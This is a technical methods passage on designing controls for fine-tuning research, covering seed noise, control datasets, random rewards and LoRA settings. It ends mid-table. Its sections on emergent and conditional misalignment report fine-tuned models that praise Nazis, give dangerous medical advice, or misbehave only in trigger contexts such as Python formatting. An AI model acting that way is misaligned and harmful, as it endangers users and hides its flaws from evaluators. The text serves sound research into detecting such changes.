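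Suppose training has no consistent effect and only moves each model a distance *n* from the base in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so two reruns would be about √2*n* ≈ 1.4*n* apart. The base would then be closer to every rerun than the reruns are to one another. Real fine-tuned weights can be similarly regular. *Model Stock* (2024) found that, in each layer, the weights of image models fine-tuned with different seeds had nearly constant lengths and nearly constant angles between them.

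Now suppose that training also moves every model by the same amount *c* in one shared direction, at right angles to the random ones. The distances become:

- from the base to a rerun: √(*c*² + *n*²)
- from one rerun to another: √2 × *n*

Comparing two reruns cancels the change they share, so that change appears only in the distance from the base. The base falls outside the band only if the shared change, *c*, is larger than the noise in a single run, *n*. Under these assumptions, a result outside the band is stronger evidence than the 1/(*k* + 1) limit suggests, but the test would miss a shared change as large as the noise. Distances based on the top 10,000 links need not follow this geometry, and Chen and colleagues do not claim that their test is conservative.

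*A result inside the band therefore means that no change was detected, but it doesn't rule one out.* For example, the GRPO-type runs had clearly changed the model, since accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks rose from 53% to about 89%. The average size of the change in activations on general text was 25.5, compared with 41.9 for SFT. Yet all five models were inside the band.

In the geometric picture, if the GRPO-type models differed from the base only by noise, they would be noticeably closer to it than to one another. They were about as far from the base as from one another. This might mean that they shared a change about as large as the noise, but links right at the cut-off could also produce this pattern. If each run keeps such a link half the time, two runs differ on it as often as a run and the base do. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

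The GRPO band is also wider than a pure rerun band, because the runs ranged from 100 to 300 steps and one of them used a different reward. A wide band makes a detection more convincing but a non-detection less convincing. To claim that GRPO had no meaningful effect, a researcher would have to decide in advance how small an effect counts as negligible, then train enough matched runs to show that the real effect is smaller. Chen and colleagues did not set such a threshold, but they report that a shift of 0.0023 in the overlap, about a tenth of the shift they found for SFT, would have stood out by two standard deviations.

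### One seed can change a study's conclusions

The size of the noise depends on what the researcher measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks comparing training data and recipes. They then trained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed, which set LoRA's starting values and the order of the data.

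| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the required final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores differed by up to 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had measured, and they abandoned five conclusions. The error bar that researchers usually report for a test of this size, ±3.4 points, covers only the chance involved in choosing the 1,000 questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Testing one model on more questions would reduce only the error from the choice of questions.

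Two runs scored almost the same and one did much worse, so the noise may come more from occasional failures than from steady variation, but three runs are too few to tell. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even if the true value is 4.4, reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and a difference of 3.2 points would take about 40.

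Other measurements hardly changed between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and their typical reasoning was between 132 and 152 words long. The similar lengths are better evidence of consistency, because the rate of Greek reasoning was near its maximum and had little room to vary. In a model diff, too, some features could vary between runs while others stay stable. A researcher who diffed only seed 43 might have found features related to answer format and attributed them to Greek training, even though the other two runs had much less trouble with the format.

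A large effect can be detected even when runs of the same recipe vary. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models with different seeds at each setting and scored how harmful their answers were. In the most variable case the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, but every fine-tuned model was more harmful than its base, so the results show that fine-tuning increased harmfulness. If two different recipes were run once each and scored 0.75 and 0.80, however, the difference could be due to the seeds alone.

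Researchers also can't reuse a noise estimate from another task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measured accuracy over five seeds and found a variance of 0.07 on a test of recognising duplicate questions and 12.83 on a test of cause and effect, or standard deviations of about 0.3 and 3.6 points.

### Independent seeds and matched seeds

Measuring noise requires independent seeds, but a comparison between two recipes may be more precise if both use the same seeds. Suppose a researcher trains recipes A and B with seed 1, then both with seed 2, and so on. If seed 1 puts difficult examples last, it may lower both scores but have less effect on the difference between them.

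*FlowCred* (2026), a study of training video generators, gives the formula. If the results of the two recipes have variances σ_A² and σ_B² and covariance σ_AB, the variance of their average difference over *M* seeds is

- with independent seeds: (σ_A² + σ_B²) / *M*
- with matched seeds: (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2σ_AB) / *M*

For example, suppose both recipes have a standard deviation of 4 points. With independent seeds, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If matching the seeds gives results with a correlation of 0.8, that standard deviation falls to 2.5 points. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) stresses that matching helps only when the correlation is positive. Matching makes no difference if the correlation is zero, and it makes the comparison noisier if the correlation is negative.

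Matching seeds seems to have reduced the noise in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which trained GRPO and a variant called VEPO with the same three seeds. On the smaller model, VEPO's gains over GRPO were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Their standard deviation is about 0.17, while the two methods' reported spreads imply about 0.76 for independent seeds. Both numbers are rough because there are only three seeds. The benefit also isn't guaranteed for reinforcement learning, because two methods with the same seed will sample different answers as soon as their models differ.

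Matching seeds also changes how the *p*-value is calculated. The 1/35 limit assumes that any of the eight runs could swap places with any other. In four matched pairs, only the two runs within a pair can swap, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 arrangements. If recipe A is ahead in all four pairs, the *p*-value is 2/16, or 1/8. Matching gives a better estimate of the difference, but it needs more pairs to reach the same level of significance by counting arrangements alone.

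Using a single shared seed can make two training methods look much more alike than they are. Nikolich and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with a version that trains only on correct answers. With one shared seed, the two methods' weight updates had a cosine similarity of 0.996, while the same method run with two different seeds reached at most 0.36. Much of the agreement between the methods came from the adapter's shared starting values. Researchers who match seeds should therefore use several, and compare the similarity between methods with the similarity between runs of one method that use different seeds.

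### Telling run noise from dictionary noise

A feature that appears in one diff but not the next may have changed because of the training run or the dictionary. Two reruns and two dictionaries are enough to see which is more likely. The researcher trains two SAE dictionaries on the base model with different seeds, finds a pair of matching features, and measures how much each feature's average activation increases in each rerun. The table gives three invented outcomes for a refusal feature.

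| Outcome | Run A, SAE 1 | Run A, SAE 2 | Run B, SAE 1 | Run B, SAE 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run noise | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Dictionary noise | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| A mixture | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

In the first outcome, both SAEs show a large increase in run A and a small one in run B. Averaging over the SAEs gives 1.85 for run A and 0.65 for run B. The difference therefore comes from training, and more reruns would show how common each result is. In the second outcome, the two runs have the same average, but SAE 1 gives 1.85 and SAE 2 gives 0.65. More reruns would not help, because the two SAEs probably define the feature differently.

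In the third outcome, the result depends on which run is paired with which SAE. This is easy to miss because both runs average 1.25 and the two SAEs average 1.3 and 1.2. It could happen if refusal moves in a slightly different direction in each run and each SAE's feature is closer to the direction from a different run. Someone who changed the run and the SAE at the same time, comparing run A with SAE 1 to run B with SAE 2, would see 1.9 and 1.8 and wrongly conclude that the finding was stable.

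Crosscoders need a different layout because each one trains on a particular fine-tuned model. "Crosscoder seed 1" for run A and "crosscoder seed 1" for run B are separate dictionaries, so the researcher can't compare the columns of the table. The researcher can instead train at least two crosscoders for each run. If two crosscoders for the same run disagree as much as crosscoders for different runs do, there is no evidence of run noise beyond the dictionary noise.

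The estimate of dictionary noise also depends on what the dictionary seeds vary. Lim and colleagues changed only the starting weights of their SAEs and kept the data in the same order, which they say probably made the features easier to match. Varying the order as well would give a fuller estimate.

Two reruns and two base-trained SAEs are enough to spot a large problem but not to measure it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats three seeds as the minimum for separating sources of variance, and warns that even then the estimates are imprecise. In its test of several SAE designs, the choice of seed changed which design came first on 25 of 34 measures. Three reruns and three base-trained SAEs give nine measurements but require only three fine-tuning runs, because each SAE can be used on all three models.

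## What should the control model be trained on?

The control model should be trained on data that match the fine-tuned model's training data in everything except the content the claim is about. The untouched base model is a weak control because fine-tuning on almost any data, even meaningless text, changes a network.

Researchers have several ways to keep the training fixed and alter what it teaches:

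| Control data | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Other natural text | Optimiser settings and amount of training | Topic, format and task |
| Same format, harmless content | The above, plus the format and ideally the prompts | What the answers teach |
| Same pairs, half with preferences swapped | The above, plus every word of the text | Which answers training favours |
| Same questions, random rewards | The questions and the training algorithm | Whether rewards track correctness |
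| Scrambled text | The words and their frequencies | Word order, and with it most of the meaning |

These controls rule out different explanations. A feature that is missing from a model trained on Wikipedia could still come from the chat format, and only a control trained on the same format would show whether it does.

### Instructions, Wikipedia, code and scrambled words

Altaf fine-tuned two small pretrained models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and SmolLM2 360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with each article's words shuffled. For each model, the runs used the same optimiser settings and number of training tokens, though the code runs took fewer steps. He then compared the stable rank of the weight updates, given here as a fraction of the maximum (lower means more concentrated).

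| Training data | Qwen2.5 0.5B | SmolLM2 360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.097 | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Python code | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Random noise | 0.436 | 0.354 |

The instruction updates look highly structured compared with noise, but the Wikipedia and code runs show that this structure is not specific to instruction tuning. On Qwen, all three values are nearly the same. On SmolLM2, the differences are larger than those between seeds, so the data had some effect on the shape, but the instruction update falls between the other two.

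This result applies only to the shape of the update. Altaf found that the update's direction depended heavily on the data. Two instruction runs with different seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.19 on Qwen and 0.42 on SmolLM2, while the instruction and Wikipedia updates had similarities of 0.006 and 0.004, respectively. A control can therefore rule out one kind of signature without ruling out another. The runs were also imperfectly matched, because the instruction runs trained only on the answers and the other runs trained on every token.

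Training on scrambled text produced the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the squared size in a single direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. This is surprising because a model can learn little from scrambled text beyond which words are common, so one might expect an update close to noise. The updates were also slightly larger than those from ordinary Wikipedia text. Altaf tested whether the model was just learning to favour frequent words, but found signs of that in the instruction and code runs too. He has no explanation, and he trained only one scrambled model of each type.

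Training on scrambled text is a poor approximation of training that teaches nothing, because a pretrained model has already learned to predict grammatical sentences and may have to change a lot when the grammar disappears. The control is still useful for showing that a pattern can arise without meaningful content, but it shouldn't be used to decide how much of a change to subtract.

### Swapping the preferences

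DPO allows a much closer match, because a researcher can change which preferences the model learns without changing the text. Altaf trained the Qwen SFT model by DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. For the control, he used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them. This left no overall preference to learn, whereas swapping every pair would have trained the model on the opposite preferences.

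On about 190 held-out pairs, real DPO raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's 65% of the time, and 74% in a second run. The control did so 51% of the time, which is chance, as intended. Yet the two updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 for real DPO and 0.055 for the control. Almost none of the update's shape came from learning the preferences, at least at this modest level of learning.

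The directions of the updates did separate the two kinds of training, but only with a measure that keeps track of sign. Reversing a pair reverses its push on the weights, and a measure that ignores sign can't see this. By one such measure, the real run overlapped with the control (0.27) about as much as with its own rerun (0.28). The signed cosine gave a different picture:

| Updates compared | Signed cosine | Training pairs in common |
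|---|---|---|
| Two real DPO runs | 0.084 | 16% |
| First real run and swapped control | 0.040 | 100%, half of them reversed |
| Second real run and swapped control | 0.001 | 16%, about half of them reversed |

The two real runs agree most, as they should if both learned the same preferences, but the pairs they share could produce much the same pattern. Suppose there were no common preference to learn, and every pair pushed the weights in its own unrelated direction. Two runs with 16% of their pairs in common would then have a cosine of about 0.16. A real run and the swapped control would have a cosine of about zero, because the pushes from the reversed pairs would cancel those from the unchanged pairs. Real training doesn't fit this assumption exactly, as the 0.040 shows, but the calculation makes it hard to read 0.084 as a measure of preference learning.

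Altaf also does not interpret the cosines as a measure of the preference signal alone, and notes that he has only one swapped run on one model. A better test would be to train several real and several swapped models, with no training pairs shared between runs.

### Same requests, different answers

A control for SFT can keep the user's requests and change the answers, or keep the answers and change the requests. Betley and colleagues used both kinds of control in their 2025 work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. They trained models to give users insecure code without warning them. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

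*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. The "secure" data paired the same requests with secure code. The "educational" data kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control model became broadly misaligned in the original tests.

The secure control rules out the explanation that any training on coding requests causes misalignment. The educational control seems to rule out the insecure code itself as the cause, because its answers were the same as in the harmful dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in the intentions the answers implied, since a teacher's request gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code.

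The educational control was later found to be less clean than it looked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same datasets, with seven seeds for each control. They asked the test questions both on their own and with a statement that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the request was legitimate.

| Control data | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, educational wording |
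|---|---|---|
| Secure code | near 0% | near 0% |
| Insecure code for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

The insecure code had made the educational model misaligned, but mostly in contexts that resembled its training. The effect depends on the model, since the rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had already reported some misalignment in educational models told that the user was teaching a cybersecurity class, though the same prompt had no such effect on the base model. The educational models still wrote insecure code about as often as the models trained on the original insecure dataset.

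A model diff could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher finds a feature for malicious behaviour in the insecure model and checks whether the educational model has it too. The feature might be inactive on ordinary text, which would suggest that the innocent requests had prevented the change, but active on text about teaching. The probe text should therefore include examples that resemble the control's training data.

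### Why narrow training shows up on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a trace even where the text has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that they could often read off the subject of the training data from the first few tokens of random web pages. They ran 10,000 texts through the base and fine-tuned models and, at each of the first five token positions, computed the average change in the middle layer's activations:

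*δ* = average of (*h′* − *h*)

Averaging tends to cancel whatever depends on the particular text, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model adds almost regardless of the input.

The shift was interpreted in two ways. A technique called Patchscope inserts it into a short prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, and records which words the model predicts instead. Steering adds the shift to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generates text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, Patchscope gave words such as "Culinary". When the same model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about baking cakes. Another model had acquired a liking for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and its shift gave "cat" and "kitty".

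The method worked on most of the 33 model organisms tested. An AI agent that had these readouts and could ask the models five questions identified the broad training objective for 91% of the models. An agent without the readouts managed 39% with 50 questions. Other language models graded the agents, which adds some noise, but the gap is large.

The shift mostly reflects the topic of the training data, which is often not what the researcher wants to explain. If the researcher claims that training installed false beliefs about baking, the control should be trained on an equally narrow set of documents containing true facts about baking. Its shift would probably produce words about cakes too. Varied web pages have no single topic, so if the control were trained on them, every cake-related difference would look like an effect of the false facts.

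Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about the same subject, a model can predict the documents better by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the base model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning text in all three models they tested. It improved predictions on ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting would imply. The Gemma result was unclear because replacing almost any direction in that model did some damage.

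This makes it doubtful that results from narrow model organisms apply to ordinary post-training. Chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no readable shift. The narrow trace was also strong enough to read even when Minder and colleagues compared the organism with the pretrained model, a difference that includes all of the chat tuning. A diffing method that identifies what the cake model was trained on may be detecting the narrowness of its data, and could fail on a model whose flaw came from a small part of a large and varied dataset.

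### Does mixing in other data remove the change?

Mixing in unrelated text weakens the trace, but the underlying change may still be there. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts, the trace weakened substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the core topic.

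The trace may have shrunk partly because the model learned less. In the Llama model, adding only 4,000 texts reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Training on fewer documents had the same two effects. A fair comparison would therefore use models that learned the facts equally well and differ only in how varied their training data were.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that mixing can confine a behaviour to certain contexts without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. The last column shows the results when the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as a Python string.

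| Insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, plain question | Misaligned answers, Python formatting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

A second dataset showed the same pattern. GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

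These experiments measured behaviour, not activations, so they don't prove that the shift found by Minder and colleagues survives mixing in some hidden form. But they make it risky to conclude from a weak trace on random web pages that mixing has removed the effect. If the model under study was trained on mixed data, the control should use the same mixture in the same proportions, with only the part in question replaced. Otherwise the two models' training data will differ in narrowness as well as content.

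### Random rewards

GRPO has no example answers to swap, but a researcher can break the link between the model's answers and their rewards. The simplest way is to toss a coin for each answer and reward it on heads. One would expect the model to learn nothing useful from these rewards.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

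| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A researcher who compared the trained model only with its base would have credited all 29.1 points of improvement to learning which answers were correct. The control, which was rewarded by coin toss, gained 21.4 points without that information. This result did not carry over to the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, whose models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards.

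Random rewards can change a model because GRPO favours some outputs over others. An answer's average advantage under random rewards is zero, so without clipping the updates should cancel over many samples. Clipping stops GRPO from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion of its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours whatever the model already does often.

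For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit was writing Python code in its answers, though it had no way to run the code. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to as much as 95.6%. The habit was useful, because before training the model was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Making every answer start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

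Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, arguing that Qwen had seen the test before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards steadily improved performance. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat template, since the untrained model already scored much higher without the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to layers that it describes as switching Qwen from reasoning to recall.

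Neither clipping nor memorisation seems to be enough to explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that the clipping bias is too small for a model to learn anything from it directly, and report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They suggest that strong models suffer less from random rewards because they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

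Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea by training two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same saved answers with the same random rewards, in 16 paired runs. One checkpoint came from the end of the main pretraining stage and the other from early in mid-training. When both trained on answers written by the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the text and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the starting checkpoint. The test problems were synthetic, so memorised answers can't fully explain the gains.

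Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A prompt can therefore cue the model to use particular skills even when it contains no problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the clipping, memorisation and model-strength explanations and describes the question as open.

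For a model diff, a random-reward control removes information about which answers are correct and leaves almost everything else in place. If a feature for Python code grows stronger with both correct and random rewards, correctness feedback was not needed to strengthen it. Reinforcement learning may still have caused the change through clipping, which is part of the algorithm. The result may also depend on the point in training at which the researcher compares the models. In Shao and colleagues' runs with correct rewards, code use rose quickly and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

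A single random-reward run is a weak control because these runs vary so much, so the control needs its own set of reruns. When Mao and colleagues trained the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers, it gained only 4.5 points on average, but one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Giving every answer a reward of zero would avoid the variation only because all the advantages would be zero and the model would not change.

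## How should adapter rank be matched, and what does the rank of an update show?

A control for a LoRA model should use the same adapter rank, scaling, target layers, initialisation and learning rate. Matching the rank alone is not enough, because two runs of equal rank can take steps of very different sizes. The measured rank of a finished update is even harder to interpret, because it depends on the formula used to calculate it and pure noise can give almost the same number.

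### What each LoRA setting controls

LoRA replaces a weight matrix *W* with

*W′* = *W* + γ*BA*

The two thin matrices are *B*, with *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows, where *r* is the rank. Their product is a sum of *r* terms, each of which is a column of *B* times the matching row of *A*.

The multiplier γ sets how strongly the adapter acts on the model. Most software computes it from a setting called α, usually as α/*r* but sometimes as α/√*r*, and some researchers use a constant. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) used rank 16, α = 64 and the square-root rule, which gives γ = 16, whereas α/*r* would have given 4. Two papers could therefore both report "rank 16, α = 64" with multipliers that differ by a factor of four.

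The target layers are the matrices that receive an adapter. Language models have attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and MLP matrices, which process each token separately. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that adapters on only the attention matrices at rank 256 learned less well than adapters on only the MLP matrices at rank 128, although both sets had about 0.25 billion parameters. Matching rank or parameter count doesn't make up for a difference in target layers. If the model under study has MLP adapters and the control doesn't, a feature might be missing from the control only because the matrices that would produce it weren't trained.

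### Equal rank, unequal steps

The size of a LoRA step depends on several settings at once. Thinking Machines show that, with the common Adam optimiser, two combinations of them determine how training proceeds:

- α × (initial size of *A*) × (learning rate of *B*) sets the size of the first updates.
- (initial size of *A*) / (learning rate of *A*) sets how many steps *A* needs to move well away from its random start.

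Rank has little effect early in training if γ = α/*r* and α stays fixed. Each of the *r* terms in *BA* has the same expected first change, so dividing by *r* turns their sum into an average. The early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. If γ is constant instead, the sum grows with *r*, so higher-rank runs take larger steps at the same learning rate.

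Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best learning rate changes with rank in three common set-ups, and their experiments on Llama 3.2 1B followed the same pattern:

| Matrix that starts random | Multiplier γ | Best learning rate as rank grows |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | constant | falls in proportion to 1/√*r* |
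| *A* | 1/*r* | stays about the same |
| *B* | constant | stays about the same, and close to the best rate for full fine-tuning |

In the first set-up, raising the rank from 16 to 64 halves the best learning rate. A researcher who changed only the rank would therefore compare a well-tuned run with one whose learning rate is twice the best value. The common practice of setting α to 2*r* has this effect because it fixes γ at 2 under the usual rule.

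Because many settings interact, it makes sense to report the relative size of the finished update, ‖γ*BA*‖/‖*W*‖, along with the rank. If that ratio is 1% in one model and 4% in the other, the two runs differed in more than rank, however similar their configuration files are.

### Can a LoRA run be the control for a fully fine-tuned model?

A LoRA run can be a fair control for a claim about behaviour, provided each method's learning rate is tuned separately. Alderete and colleagues tested this on a 400-million-parameter model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds each for LoRA and full fine-tuning. They started with conventional learning rates, 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. They then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data and repeated the comparison at the best ones, which were a quarter of the conventional rates for both methods.

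| Learning rates | LoRA accuracy | Full fine-tuning accuracy | Full minus LoRA, points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 82.6% | 84.6% | +2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Chosen by search | 84.4% | 84.1% | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |

With the conventional rates, full fine-tuning looks better, and running 15 seeds makes the result look reliable. With tuned rates, the difference disappears, and the whole interval lies within the 2-point margin that Alderete and colleagues set in advance for calling the methods equivalent. More seeds would not have revealed the problem, because every LoRA run used the same poorly chosen rate.

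LoRA was much more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. On the validation data, LoRA scored between 86.3% and 86.9% at the lower rates, 83.6% at the conventional rate and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning fell only to 83.2% at five times its own conventional rate. Tuning the learning rate also reduced the standard deviation between LoRA seeds from 1.99 points to 0.65, so a poor learning rate can increase the variation between reruns as well as shift the average.

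The equivalence result covers one small model and one task, and Alderete and colleagues did not tune the learning rates for the text-generating model they also tested. But a much broader study, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. Across more than 3,000 experiments, learning rate mattered more than any other setting. With good settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the 20 variants designed to improve on it.

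Thinking Machines found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if the adapter has enough capacity for the dataset, covers all the layers (especially the MLP matrices), and trains with a moderate batch size. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity, and even rank 1 was enough in their experiments. They estimate that the reward for each sampled answer supplies about one bit. By that estimate, their run on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplied about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters.

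A LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model can perform equally well and still differ internally. In the function-calling experiments, full-parameter SFT moved Qwen3 1.7B about five times as far from its base as LoRA SFT did at the same learning rate. If LoRA needs a rate ten times as high, the shared rate probably favoured full fine-tuning, so the gap may be due more to step size than to the choice of method.

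A LoRA control is more informative when it develops the feature being studied than when it doesn't. If a fully fine-tuned model and its LoRA control both develop a refusal feature, the feature doesn't depend on training every weight. If only the fully fine-tuned model develops it, the difference could come from the data, the adapter's limited rank or its step size. A fully fine-tuned control is needed to rule out the last two.

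### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also leave a mark on the weights that has little to do with what the data taught. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple one-direction matrices, each with a strength called its singular value. Full fine-tuning barely changes the strongest directions. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often adds new ones, which they named intruder dimensions. A direction *y* of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity with every direction *xᵢ* of the original matrix is below a threshold ε:

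maxᵢ cos(*y*, *xᵢ*) < ε

In Llama 2 7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 256, but not at rank 2,048, where the update looked much like one from full fine-tuning. With α fixed at 8, intruders appeared at every rank, while setting α = 2*r* produced fewer. Higher learning rates produced more, and the random seed made no difference.

Intruders affect behaviour too. Shuttleworth and colleagues took a rank-256 model trained on mathematics and shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. The model recovered a third of the general ability it had lost in fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%.

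In *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) calculate a critical strength θ from the singular values of an original weight matrix. They predict that an intruder will emerge once the strongest direction of γ*BA* exceeds θ. The prediction was within a factor of two of the true threshold on 82% of layers, though a single well-chosen constant for each adapter would have done as well on that test. The formula is more useful for telling which layers will have intruders. Real adapters usually produced intruders somewhat earlier than predicted.

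Among models trained with the same rank-256 recipe, the share of layers with intruders was 0% in OLMo 2, between 8% and 17% in Qwen and Llama, and 91% in Mistral. Halving Mistral's learning rate cut its share to 27%. Full fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama spread the update over hundreds of directions, and the strongest direction typically reached less than 1% of the critical strength.

If a researcher compares a DPO model trained with LoRA to an SFT model trained with full fine-tuning and finds strong new directions only in the DPO model, LoRA alone could explain the difference. Even two LoRA runs of equal rank could differ this way if one used twice the learning rate.

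### Do the features change with rank?

Few studies have compared SAE features across ranks, and the evidence is weak. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained adapters for Gemma 2 9B at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the same instructions. He subtracted the base model's activations from each fine-tuned model's and trained a separate SAE on the differences at each of six layers.

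At layer 38, the number of features active per token rose from 30.3 at rank 4 to 41.7 at rank 32. But the higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data better, with a final loss of 0.99 compared with 1.13, so the extra features may come from learning more. Each rank had only one seed, and the count did not rise steadily at every layer. At layer 18, it fell from 13.8 at rank 4 to 10.6 at rank 8.

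The feature directions appeared not to depend on rank. At every rank, the main directions of the new SAEs were at an average angle of about 74 degrees to those of a public SAE for the base model. Prasanth K takes this as evidence that LoRA works in a separate part of the activation space. However, two random sets of 256 directions, the number compared from each SAE, would be about 77 degrees apart on average in the same 3,584-dimensional space.

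The other similarity measure has the same problem. For each new feature, Prasanth K found the most similar of the base SAE's 16,384 features. The median similarity was about 0.066, which he compares with an expected value of zero for random directions. But the best match among 16,384 random directions would also have a similarity of about 0.066, and zero is the expected value only for a single random pair. The new features are therefore oriented almost randomly relative to the old ones, and many may have hardly moved from their random starting values.

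The study's stated limitations include that it did not compare two base-model SAEs and that the adapters did not change the model's answers to test prompts. The study can't show whether rank affects which features fine-tuning creates. A better test would encode all the models with one fixed dictionary, repeat each rank with several seeds, and compare adapters that had learned the task equally well.

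### Five ways to measure the rank of an update

Researchers also measure the rank of a finished update, Δ*W* = *W′* − *W*, to find out whether training changed the weights in a few directions or many. A LoRA update's rank can't exceed the one the developer chose. A fully fine-tuned update almost always has full rank in the strict sense, because even its weakest directions are not exactly zero, so researchers use softer measures that give little weight to those directions.

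Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of Δ*W*. Let *pᵢ* = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ² be each direction's share of the squared size, often called its energy, and let *qᵢ* = σᵢ/Σσⱼ. The table applies five measures to a small invented update with singular values 8, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The energy shares are 0.8 for the first direction and 0.05 for each of the others.

| Measure | Formula | Invented update (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
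| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01σ₁ | 5 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ *qᵢ* ln *qᵢ*) | 4 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest *k* with *p*₁ + … + *pₖ* ≥ 0.9 | 3 |
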